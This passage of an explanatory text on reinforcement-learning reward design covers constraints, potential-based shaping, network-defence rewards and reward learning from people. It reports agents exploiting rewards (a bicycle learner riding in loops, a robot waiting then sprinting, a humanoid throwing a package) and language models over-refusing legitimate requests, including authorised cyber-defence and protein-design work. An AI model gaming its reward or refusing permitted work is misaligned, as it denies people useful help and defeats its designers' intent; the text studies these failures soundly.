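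Ramirez and colleagues give the continuous example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. With any weight below 1 on sin x, the best choice is x = π/2, which breaks the limit. With any weight above 1, it is x = 0, which is far more cautious than necessary. The answer to the constrained problem lies between the two, and no weight produces it. An agent that flips from one extreme to the other after a small change in a weight may have this kind of problem, which more tuning will not fix. The usual multiplier update doesn't settle in this example either, but a damped version found the right answer at every limit tested.

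A constraint can make the cart choose the compromise between the wards. If the cart has to keep to one of the three policies and make at least four west deliveries, (4, 4) gives it the most east deliveries. But constrained reinforcement learning normally applies constraints to averages, and the cart can choose a policy at random at the start of each shift. If it serves only the east ward on 60 percent of shifts and only the west ward on the rest, it averages six east and four west deliveries, which meets the requirement and beats the compromise. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under constraints may have to be random, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process.

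If the wards can store supplies, the mixture is better. If both need fresh supplies on every shift, the mixture always leaves one of them without, although the average looks fine. The designer then has to impose the minimum on each shift or score each shift by the product of the two numbers. With the product, the compromise earns 4 × 4 = 16, while the one-ward policies and any mixture of them earn 0. The designer has to multiply before averaging, because multiplying the averages would give the mixture 6 × 4 = 24.

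### Objectives and hints

Weights, limits and products all state what the designer wants. Reward shaping only offers hints, which designers can easily mistake for a payoff.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, such as minus the distance to the ward. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

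F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. They proved that this never changes which policy is best. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added term carries this guarantee.

The guarantee holds because the added terms cancel. Over a run of T steps, their discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

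Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every run, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That amount depends only on where the agent starts, so it shifts every policy's return equally and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Without discounting, a cart 30 metres from the ward would earn 30 for driving there and lose 30 for driving back, so unlike the grid robot, it would gain nothing by going back and forth. A case from the 1990s resembles the grid robot's: a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop.

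The theorem also means that potential-based shaping cannot supply a missing payoff. If the cart's reward penalizes only bumps, idling is the best policy both before and after shaping. Shaping may get the cart moving early in training, so the repair could appear to work in a short test, but a cart that learns well will go back to idling. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Better initial estimates can save a lot of training time, but the agent replaces them as it gains experience.

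A designer can lose the guarantee by failing to set the potential to zero at the end of a run. Suppose each shift ends at a time limit and the potential stays at minus the distance. A cart that finishes at the ward door then gets 30 more reward than one that stays in its bay. The cart will move to the door for that extra reward, but it still has no reason to deliver anything.

When a designer wants to change which policy is best, the added term should not cancel. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size it could not sense. The original reward penalised contact but treated all collision-free paths alike, so the arm saved time by passing within 9.6 mm of the pillars. When Hao widened the pillars from the 30 mm radius used in training to 55 mm, the arm reached its goal without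 a collision in only 9.5 percent of attempts. Hao then added a cost that begins 80 mm from a pillar and grows towards its surface, along with a penalty for going over the top. The arm learned to keep 47.9 mm away, and its success rate with the wide pillars rose to 89.4 percent.

Hao also tried leaving out the new terms and raising the collision penalty instead. Multiplying it by 25 gave 8.8 percent with the wide pillars, and multiplying it by 50 gave 18 percent. As with the bump-only cart, a heavier penalty did not make up for the missing term. However, adding the new terms made the arm's path about 19 percent longer. With pillars of the original size, the arm reached 93.5 percent of its goals at the end of training, compared with 99 percent without the new terms.

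Even without the theorem's guarantee, a bonus can preserve the most important ranking if it is small enough. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents with a score of 0 to 1 for the final answer and a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding relevant material. A fully correct answer therefore always scores higher than a completely wrong one, however good the search was, but the bonus can reverse the ranking of answers whose scores differ by less than 0.25. Before choosing the final weight, the developers applied different weights to 3,840 saved runs from short training sessions to see how often each would reverse a ranking.

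### The robot that waited

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used both a payoff term and penalties to train a four-legged robot in simulation to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away within six seconds. The payoff term depended only on how close the robot was to the target during the last second, so it could choose its own route and gait. Throughout the run, the robot was penalised for collisions, motor effort and jerky movement, and these penalties were larger when it walked.

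The robot learned to stand still until the last moment and then sprint to the target, because discounting made the penalties for walking count less the longer it waited. The reward included the payoff, and the robot collected it.

Suppose, for example, that each second of delay reduces the weight of a penalty by 10 percent. Walking calmly for five seconds, with a penalty of 1 per second, gives a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.10. Standing still for four seconds and then sprinting, with a penalty of 6, gives 6 × 0.66, or about 3.94. The sprint has a larger penalty before discounting but a smaller one after it, and the robot arrives at the same time either way.

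Rudin and colleagues corrected this with a small penalty that applies whenever the robot moves slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from its target. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.05 per second of standing is enough, because it raises the total penalty for waiting and sprinting to about 4.11. The robot could avoid this penalty by pacing in circles, but it would incur the penalties for walking without getting any closer.

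Because the robot seldom reached the target early in training, they also rewarded any movement in the right direction. This term was not potential-based, so it could have changed which policy was best. They removed it once the robot reached half of the maximum payoff, so the final policy did not have to satisfy it. They kept the stalling penalty because, without it, discounting would have made waiting attractive again.

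### Can one number express an objective?

Ordinary reinforcement learning combines everything the designer wants into a single number, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. It argues that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Its main example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. AlphaZero mastered openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems with separate objectives. The paper also argues that a method for the general problem will handle special cases, such as several objectives, while a method designed for a special case usually won't generalise.

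Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the single number is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss some compromises, as with the two wards. A single number also has trouble with strict priorities, such as a rule that any improvement in safety, however small, must outweigh any number of deliveries.

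Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument for separate scores is that priorities change. If the hospital decides that a bump should count as much as 20 deliveries instead of 10, a cart trained on one combined score has to learn again. A cart that has learned separately how speed affects deliveries and bumps can switch to 0.25 m/s at once. Separate scores also help people review a decision after an accident, because they show what the agent gained and gave up. Vamplew and colleagues expect designers to get the reward wrong at first, so they want agents that people can inspect and adjust.

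The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Silver and colleagues mainly ask which abilities a reward can produce, and they explicitly separate this from the older "reward hypothesis" that a single reward can express every goal. Vamplew and colleagues are more concerned with whether people can get the behaviour they want. The example of the two wards counts against weighted sums but not against single-number rewards in general, because the product of the two delivery counts is also a single number and ranks the compromise first.

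Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a single reward is enough. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of the agent, including gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
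2. Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
3. Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of the same third option does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories can scale the strength of a preference by a discount between 0 and 1, but cannot reverse it.

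Strict priorities break continuity, because no gamble can balance a small loss of safety against more deliveries. A limit on the average number of bumps breaks independence. Suppose the hospital wants as many deliveries as possible with at most one bump per shift on average. It must reject a cart that always drives at 1.5 m/s and has nine bumps per shift, and accept one that always drives at 0.05 m/s. If each cart instead works only one shift in ten and is otherwise parked, the fast cart averages 0.9 bumps per shift, which is within the limit. It also averages six deliveries to the slow cart's 0.2, so the hospital should now prefer it. No single fixed reward can rank the slow cart higher in the first case and the fast cart higher in the second.

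The product for the two wards satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth, because the value of a west delivery depends on how many east deliveries the cart has already made. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. A designer can therefore keep using the product by adding a running count of deliveries to the state.

The axioms also rule out some goals that people may reasonably hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a single reward cannot represent goals that a person cannot compare or convert into a common unit. For example, a hospital may refuse to say how many deliveries a patient's injury is worth. Roy and colleagues add that even when a suitable reward exists, it may be too complicated for a person to write. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that problems are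 usually easiest to specify with several objectives.

For someone writing a reward, the practical case for separate objectives is therefore stronger than the theoretical one. But separating the objectives does not reveal that one is missing. A cart scored separately on bumps, scrapes and complaints, but not on deliveries, still does best by staying parked, which also satisfies any limit on those three.

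## Two revised rewards put to the test: network defence and language-model refusals

Researchers have measured whether adding or replacing a reward term improves an agent's behaviour in two tasks. One is defending a simulated computer network, where the usual reward is a long list of penalties. The other is training language models, where a reward for harmlessness can teach a model to refuse ordinary requests.

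### Five rewards for a network defender

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders in two simulators. The simpler one, Yawning Titan, simulates a network of 2 to 50 machines connected in a line. An attacker enters at a fixed point and spreads from machine to machine. It attacks on 90 percent of steps and waits on the rest, and its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine to a clean state or place a decoy that delays the attacker. Each run lasts 100 steps.

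The researchers trained 25 agents on each reward in every set-up and judged them by the number of compromised machines, whatever reward they had trained on. They used the highest number reached at any moment within a step, because a count at the end would miss a machine that the attacker took over and the defender restored within the same step.

| Name used here | Reward per step | Compromised machines (average) | 95% confidence interval |
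|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.38–2.63 |
| Clean-network | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 2.02–3.36 |
| Priced | −1 per compromised machine, and a price on each defensive action except scanning | 6.21 | 5.10–7.32 |
| Per-machine | −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 5.14–7.44 |
| Total-loss | −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 9.10–11.47 |

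These averages cover all network sizes and three turn orders: attacker first, defender first and random. The first two rewards clearly beat the others, but their intervals overlap each other.

Of the five rewards, only the two best contain a positive term, which suggests that agents need rewards as well as penalties. Bates and colleagues tested this by subtracting 1 from the clean-network reward at every step, so that a clean network earned 0 and any other state earned −1. In networks of ten machines, this penalty-only version worked almost as well as the original. All 25 agents found the best possible policy when the attacker moved first. When the order of moves was random, they averaged 1.22 compromised machines, compared with 0.99 under the original reward.

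The result makes sense because every run has 100 steps, so subtracting 1 from the reward at each step lowers every policy's return by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. As with the balanced pole, a reward made only of penalties can work here because an idle defender soon incurs them.

### Why the total-loss penalty teaches so little

Under the total-loss penalty, a defender that saves one machine out of 50 gets the same reward as one that saves them all. An untrained defender sometimes loses the whole network, so it can learn to prevent that. As it improves, it receives the penalty less often and has less to learn from. Once it always saves at least one machine, every run returns 0, and the reward doesn't favour saving more. In the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, defenders trained this way had 22.8 compromised machines on average.

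The per-machine and priced rewards don't have this gap, since they subtract another point for each extra compromised machine. Comparing returns, as in the earlier pit example, shows what went wrong. When the attacker moves first, agents trained on the clean-network reward restore a machine on every step and end every step with a clean network. The table shows what that behaviour would earn under the three weaker rewards.

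| Reward | Average return of the agents trained on it | Return for a clean network at the end of every step | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-loss | 0 | 0 | wrong reward |
| Per-machine | −493 | 0 | poor learning |
| Priced | −658 | −50 (100 restores at 0.5 each) | poor learning |

Bates and colleagues warn that elaborate rewards can bias agents towards worse policies. In this turn order, though, both elaborate rewards score the better policy far higher than the policies their agents learned. The agents failed to find the better policy. With 50 machines, none of the 50 agents trained on these two rewards reached the best possible score, while all 50 trained on the clean-network and combined rewards did.

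The size of the penalties may be part of the cause. In a side experiment, Bates and colleagues found that shifting the clean-network reward by a constant could badly disrupt learning, because updates driven by large errors in the agent's value estimates outweighed the updates to its policy. Separating the two kinds of update largely solved the problem. A penalty that can reach 50 points a step might disrupt learning in a similar way, but they did not test that, and they left the learning algorithm mostly at its default settings.

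None of the rewards produced defenders that did well against an attacker with unpredictable timing. With 50 machines and a random turn order, even defenders trained on the combined reward left 18 machines compromised, and those trained on the clean-network reward left 27.

### A cleaner network and a less safe server

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, is closer to a company network. It has 13 machines in three parts: user computers, enterprise servers and an operational section that contains the key server. Firewalls force the attacker to go through the enterprise servers to reach the key server. The defender has 145 possible actions. The simulator's standard reward penalises each kind of compromise, each restore and, most heavily, each disruption of the key server.

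Here the simpler rewards gained little. The average number of compromised machines was 1.29 under the clean-network reward, 1.35 under the combined reward and 1.41 under the standard one. It was 2.77 under a reward that penalised only disruption of the key server. In the worst 5 percent of cases, the standard reward did better than the clean-network reward, with 2.02 compromised machines compared with 3.11.

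| Average per run of 100 steps | Clean-network | Combined | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the key server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to the key server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access to enterprise servers | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to user computers | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Restores by the defender | 66 | 75 | 86 |

The clean-network defenders usually held the attacker among the user computers, where it could do the least damage, but when it got through, it was more likely to disrupt the key server. The standard defenders let it move through the enterprise servers and stopped it at the last moment. Per run, the clean-network defenders allowed about 12 fewer privileged accesses but 0.25 more disruptions. If every access counts equally, they did better unless one disruption is worse than about 47 accesses. Bates and colleagues consider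 sacrificing the enterprise servers untenable in a real network, but a factory that stops whenever its key server fails might accept it.

The combined reward subtracts 1 for a disruption of the key server, yet defenders trained on it allowed about nine times as many disruptions as defenders trained without that penalty. Bates and colleagues suspect that agents trained on the simpler rewards explored too little, which better tuning might fix. Until someone shows that it does, a designer can't assume that penalizing a harm will reduce it.

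### When an unpriced cost stays low

Restoring a machine interrupts whoever is using it, so the standard reward subtracts 1 point for each restore. The clean-network reward has no such penalty, but its defenders restored less often, 66 times per run instead of 86. The standard penalties probably explain part of the difference. A restore loses as many points as leaving a user computer compromised for ten steps, so the standard defenders mostly left those computers alone and made 57 of their 86 restores on enterprise servers. The clean-network defenders made 63 of their 66 restores on user computers, which kept the attacker from getting further.

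An action that the reward doesn't penalise can thus stay rare if the easiest way to get the result seldom uses it. This depends on the task. In Yawning Titan, the same kind of reward led defenders to restore a machine on all 100 steps when the attacker moved first, but when the defender moved first, they relied on decoys and restored less than once per run. Even 66 restores in 100 steps would be a lot in an office.

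In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collect advice from a workshop of 25 specialists. They define the goal of network defence as limiting an attacker's disruption while normal users keep working. They warn that an agent trained without simulated users may defend the network well but seriously disrupt ordinary traffic. By that standard, the clean-network reward still leaves out part of the payoff, because a count of compromised machines doesn't measure disruption to ordinary traffic.

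### How a harmlessness score teaches refusal

A language model can be idle more easily than a network defender can, because it can decline to answer. If the reward measures only whether an answer is harmful, refusing earns the maximum reward on every question, including harmless ones.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw a version of this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They paid people to compare pairs of answers and trained a preference model to predict which answer people would prefer. Its predictions supplied the reward. For helpfulness, people asked for assistance and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, people tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the preference model learned to score lower.

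Early on, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The reward included helpfulness, but harmlessness was easier to learn. A model can score very well on provocative requests by recognising them and replying "I can't answer that", whereas helping people takes many different skills. During training, the harmlessness score rose to the top of its range in the comparison data, while the helpfulness score stayed well within its range.

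The data also lacked examples of good answers to harmful requests. People had picked the worse answer each time, so the model mainly learned what to avoid. Bai and colleagues wanted it to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to collect comparisons in which people chose the best answer.

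*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a related change in how Anthropic tested its models. If two answers seemed equally harmless, the people comparing them had to prefer the more thoughtful and open one to the evasive one. This separated useful refusals from blank ones, which a score for harmlessness alone does not do. With this instruction in place, models trained in the earlier way scored lower on harmlessness late in training, probably because they were becoming more evasive. A model trained with feedback from another AI system was "virtually never evasive".

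### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Refusals of legitimate requests, known as over-refusal, are still common in some fields. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were for authorised defence. Three language models refused 12.2 percent of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused none of the requests about reading logs, but 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8 percent of those about hardening a system against attack. The models date from 2024, so the figures don't describe current models.

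Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models, most of them more recent, on the same 141 prompts about protein design, a routine part of biological research. The prompts came in sets of three that described a similar task at rising levels of biological risk. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across the models.

A model can refuse many prompts without being good at spotting danger, so Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, which here is the share of the riskiest prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the risky prompts. The measure treats refusing the riskiest prompts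 as correct, which some researchers with a legitimate purpose would dispute.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that also combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones. The index is a weighted average that gives refusals more weight. Without the compliance rate, a model that refused everything would rank first.

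These measurements can't show how much over-refusal comes from the training reward, because companies also run separate programs, called classifiers, that block requests or answers. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which they read as a sign of a standard response by the service rather than a case-by-case judgement by the model. Anthropic says its classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign computer-security requests as a deliberate safety margin, and a better training reward would not prevent those blocks.

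Refusal behaviour also varies between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of refusing benign requests among recent models. In coding tests related to computer security, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI changed the reward itself with a method called safe-completions, which judges the model's answer rather than the user's request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had previously trained its models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. That approach works badly for requests with both innocent and harmful uses, where a general answer is fine but a detailed one could help someone do damage.

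One program scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product,

r = h × s.

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked. It can also serve the user's underlying interests by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. A high score on either is enough for a high h.

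Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Safety, s | Helpfulness, h | Reward, h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for stealing a car | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General overview with advice on protecting a car | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fuller overview with one detail too many | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

A reward for safety alone would give the bare refusal and the general overview the same score, but the product strongly favours the overview. A weakness, shown in the last row, is that a slightly unsafe answer can outscore a perfectly safe one if it is helpful enough. How often this happens depends on how harshly the first program scores small violations.

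OpenAI changed more than the reward. Before reinforcement learning, it also trained the model on examples of direct answers, partial answers that stay general, and refusals that give a reason and alternatives.

### What OpenAI compared

Yuan and colleagues compared the old safety training with the new in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3, which had the old training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method because the released models differ in many other ways. The comparison of released models shows how the method performed in a real product.

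The researchers tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another AI model judged the answers. In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when it was clearly benign or clearly malicious. Between the released models, safety rose by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones.

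The judge rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. In the controlled comparison, the new training raised this rating slightly on benign and unclear prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. A model can gain a point or more on malicious prompts by refusing constructively, without helping with the malicious plan, because a bare refusal rates 1, general safety information rates 2 and a concrete, appropriate alternative rates 3.

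Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. They judged safety by their own standards and did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | old training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

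The remaining failures were also less severe. In the controlled comparison, reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the AI judge rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on those prompts, but the new training improved helpfulness by about half a point.

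In the controlled comparison, however, the new model was slightly less safe in one category, malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. A reward calculated as a product can still favour a small violation, which could explain this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

The controlled comparison changed the training examples and the reward together, so it can't show how much the product contributed. It also didn't include a weighted sum or a limit on unsafe answers, which might have worked as well. Other researchers have taken up the broader idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

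### Pricing every step or rewarding the result

A designer who rewards the result has fewer numbers to get wrong than one who assigns a value to every event along the way. But the result must occur often enough during training for the agent to learn from it. In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) found a case in which it did not. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the network can be clean at the end of a step only when the attacker waits, which it does in one step in ten. The table compares two of the rewards in that situation and after the researchers gave the defender decoys.

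| Machines | No decoys: clean-network | No decoys: per-machine | Decoys: clean-network | Decoys: per-machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 | 1.36 | 8.42 |

Without decoys, the per-machine penalty left fewer compromised machines than the clean-network reward in every network of ten or more machines. With decoys, the clean-network reward did better at every network size. That reward was the same in both cases, but a defender with decoys could keep the network clean and so earn it regularly.

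In their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues add that rewarding the result works well in network defence partly because each run begins at or near the goal, with a clean network. They do not claim it is better everywhere, and it would fail in NetHack, for example, where agents hardly ever reach the amulet. For large networks, Hicks and colleagues suggest starting training on small ones and increasing the size, so that the agent reaches the goal early.

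Penalties give an agent more frequent feedback, but they can fail unpredictably. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) multiplied the larger penalties in an earlier version of the company-network simulator by ten and left the smallest unchanged. This made no significant difference against an attacker that headed straight for the key server. But against one that explored each part of the network first, the defenders' average score, measured with the original penalties, fell from −17.0 to −42.2.

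Penalties of the wrong relative size may not be the whole explanation. Dividing every penalty by ten, which cannot change the ranking of policies, lowered the score against the second attacker to −43.7. Adding a small reward for every step without a penalty made little difference against either attacker.

For a language model, the result is easy to reach because the scoring programs rate every finished answer, but it is hard to judge well. OpenAI's reward, the product of two programs' scores, needs no separate value for each sentence or refusal, but it depends on those programs to recognise harmful details and useful alternatives.

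To check whether the result occurs often enough, a designer can run an untrained agent and count how often it earns the reward. If the hospital cart occasionally makes a delivery by chance, it can learn from a reward for each delivery. If it never makes one, the designer can start with a short, empty corridor or add temporary hints. The designer still needs a separate penalty or limit for any serious harm that can happen without preventing the result, such as when the cart bumps into a patient and injures them but still completes its delivery.

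## How to learn the missing term from people or from a language model

A weighted sum, a limit or a product can repair the hospital cart's reward if the designer knows that the reward omits deliveries and can choose a suitable number. Designers often lack both pieces of information, but they may still be able to recover them from the reward they wrote, from people's choices between runs, or from a plain description that a language model turns into code.

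### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, the source of the earlier example of Alice and the lava, treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. Alice's robot has to reach a target quickly, and she prefers it to drive on dirt rather than grass. The method has five steps:

1. List candidate true rewards, each of which gives a weight to every kind of terrain, including lava.
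2. Work out how the robot would behave under Alice's written reward on the ground where she tested it.
3. Score that behaviour under each candidate. The method assumes that designers make mistakes but tend to write rewards that work in their own tests. The chance that Alice would write this reward is therefore proportional to e^(β × score), where a larger β stands for a more skilful designer.
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn these chances into a probability for each candidate.
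5. In a new place, choose the route whose worst score under the plausible candidates is highest.

Suppose Alice could have written either of two rewards. The first leads the robot along a route with no grass, and the second leads it across three squares of grass. If β is 1, a designer who loses a point for each square of grass would write the first reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95 percent. A designer who gains a point per square would write it only about 5 percent of the time. Alice wrote the first, so if she was equally likely beforehand to be either kind of designer, there is now about a 95 percent chance that she dislikes grass.

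Neither route crosses lava, so Alice's choice is equally likely under every possible weight on lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. Some plausible weights make lava disastrous, so the robot drives around it.

In the paper's simulations, the test maps were 5 percent lava and the training map had none. The cautious robot avoided lava more reliably than one that maximised the written reward. It did so even with no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a program that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot that followed the written reward could go wrong because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target. The labels also made it harder for the cautious robot to infer which true rewards were plausible.

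The method also needs a candidate close to the true reward. If the cart's data do not record deliveries, no candidate can reward them.

### How caution can lead back to inaction

Whether this method would help a cart with a bump-only reward depends on how the designer tested the reward. If the test cart chose its own speed, it crawled, and the designer kept the reward anyway, which the method would treat as evidence that the designer is happy with crawling. If the test cart always drove at 0.4 m/s and learned only to steer, any weight on deliveries would have produced much the same behaviour, so the right weight would remain uncertain.

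The candidate rewards might give 0, 0.1 or 0.2 for each delivery and subtract 1 for each bump. If the cart compares each speed with staying parked, the worst case is always that deliveries are worth 0, so it crawls at 0.05 m/s, just as it did under the bump-only reward. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges this limitation: a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones.

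The result depends on what the agent compares its options with. If every candidate gives the starting state a score of zero, a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is. The paper also tests comparing each option with the agent's behaviour in training, which for the cart means its rounds at 0.4 m/s. Driving slower would be worse if deliveries are worth 0.2, and driving faster would be worse if they are worth nothing, so the cart keeps to 0.4 m/s. A shift is then worth 9.6 instead of 1.9.

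Comparison with training behaviour also worked best in the paper's tests, probably because the new maps resembled the old one. It would work less well for a cart that had stayed parked during its tests. The paper predicts that asking the designer further questions will be key to using this kind of uncertainty well.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A simple question to ask is which of two runs is better. The usual way to turn the answers into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each run a score R and sets the probability that a person prefers run A to run B at

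P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50 percent. A lead of 1 raises the chance of choosing the higher-scoring option to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program learns the scores by adjusting the reward function to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

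Suppose hospital staff compare an idle shift with one that has 20 deliveries and one bump, and 90 percent prefer the working shift. To match that preference, the working shift must score ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the idle one. The bump-only reward must be missing something, because it gives the working shift −1 and the idle one 0, and with those scores only 27 percent would be expected to choose the working shift.

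If the new reward gives a for each delivery and subtracts b for each bump, this comparison requires 20a − b = 2.2. Many pairs of weights satisfy that, so the staff also compare the working shift with one that has 30 deliveries and two bumps. If they split evenly, the two shifts have equal scores, so one bump must cancel out ten deliveries. The weights are then a = 0.22 and b = 2.2, and the cart's best speed is 0.5 m/s. The staff don't have to choose the penalty for a bump directly, but the even split is needed to infer it, because a unanimous choice would show only which shift was better.

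*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) explains that people compare runs more consistently than they score them, partly because scoring requires them to keep a scale in mind, and that scale tends to drift. Someone who sees a parked cart beside a working one can tell that the parked cart is safe but useless. To score how useless it is, they would need a common unit for deliveries and bumps.

However, people can only judge what they see. If every run has about the same number of deliveries, comparing runs gives no information about what a delivery is worth. The 2017 paper used clips of one to two seconds. A clip that short would rarely show a cart making a delivery, so a parked cart might look as good as a moving one, or better. When the reward leaves out the payoff, people should compare whole shifts, including idle ones.

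The learned scores also have no natural zero, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. Scoring each run separately can lose information. *Robometer* (2026) found that a robot reward model ranked runs better when it learned preferences by examining two videos together. Its ranking measure was 0.655, compared with 0.325 for separate Bradley–Terry scores.

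### Language models that write reward code

A language model can also write the reward function itself. In *Eureka* (2023), the model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several rewards. An agent trains on each, and a fitness function scores the results. The language model then revises the best reward, and the cycle repeats.

Someone still has to supply the fitness function. If it penalized only bumps, the search would get better at producing carts that stay idle. Even a fitness function that measures the right result can ignore how the agent achieves it. In one simulated task, a humanoid robot was supposed to push a package gently to a target, but Eureka's reward led it to throw the package.

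*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) added a model that analyses videos of the trained agent. It splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each one from the video, describes what went wrong and revises the reward code. The researchers compared this method with Eureka and with human-written rewards, using GPT-5 and the same computing budget for both automated methods. A different model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the behaviour followed the instruction, on a scale converted to 0 to 1.

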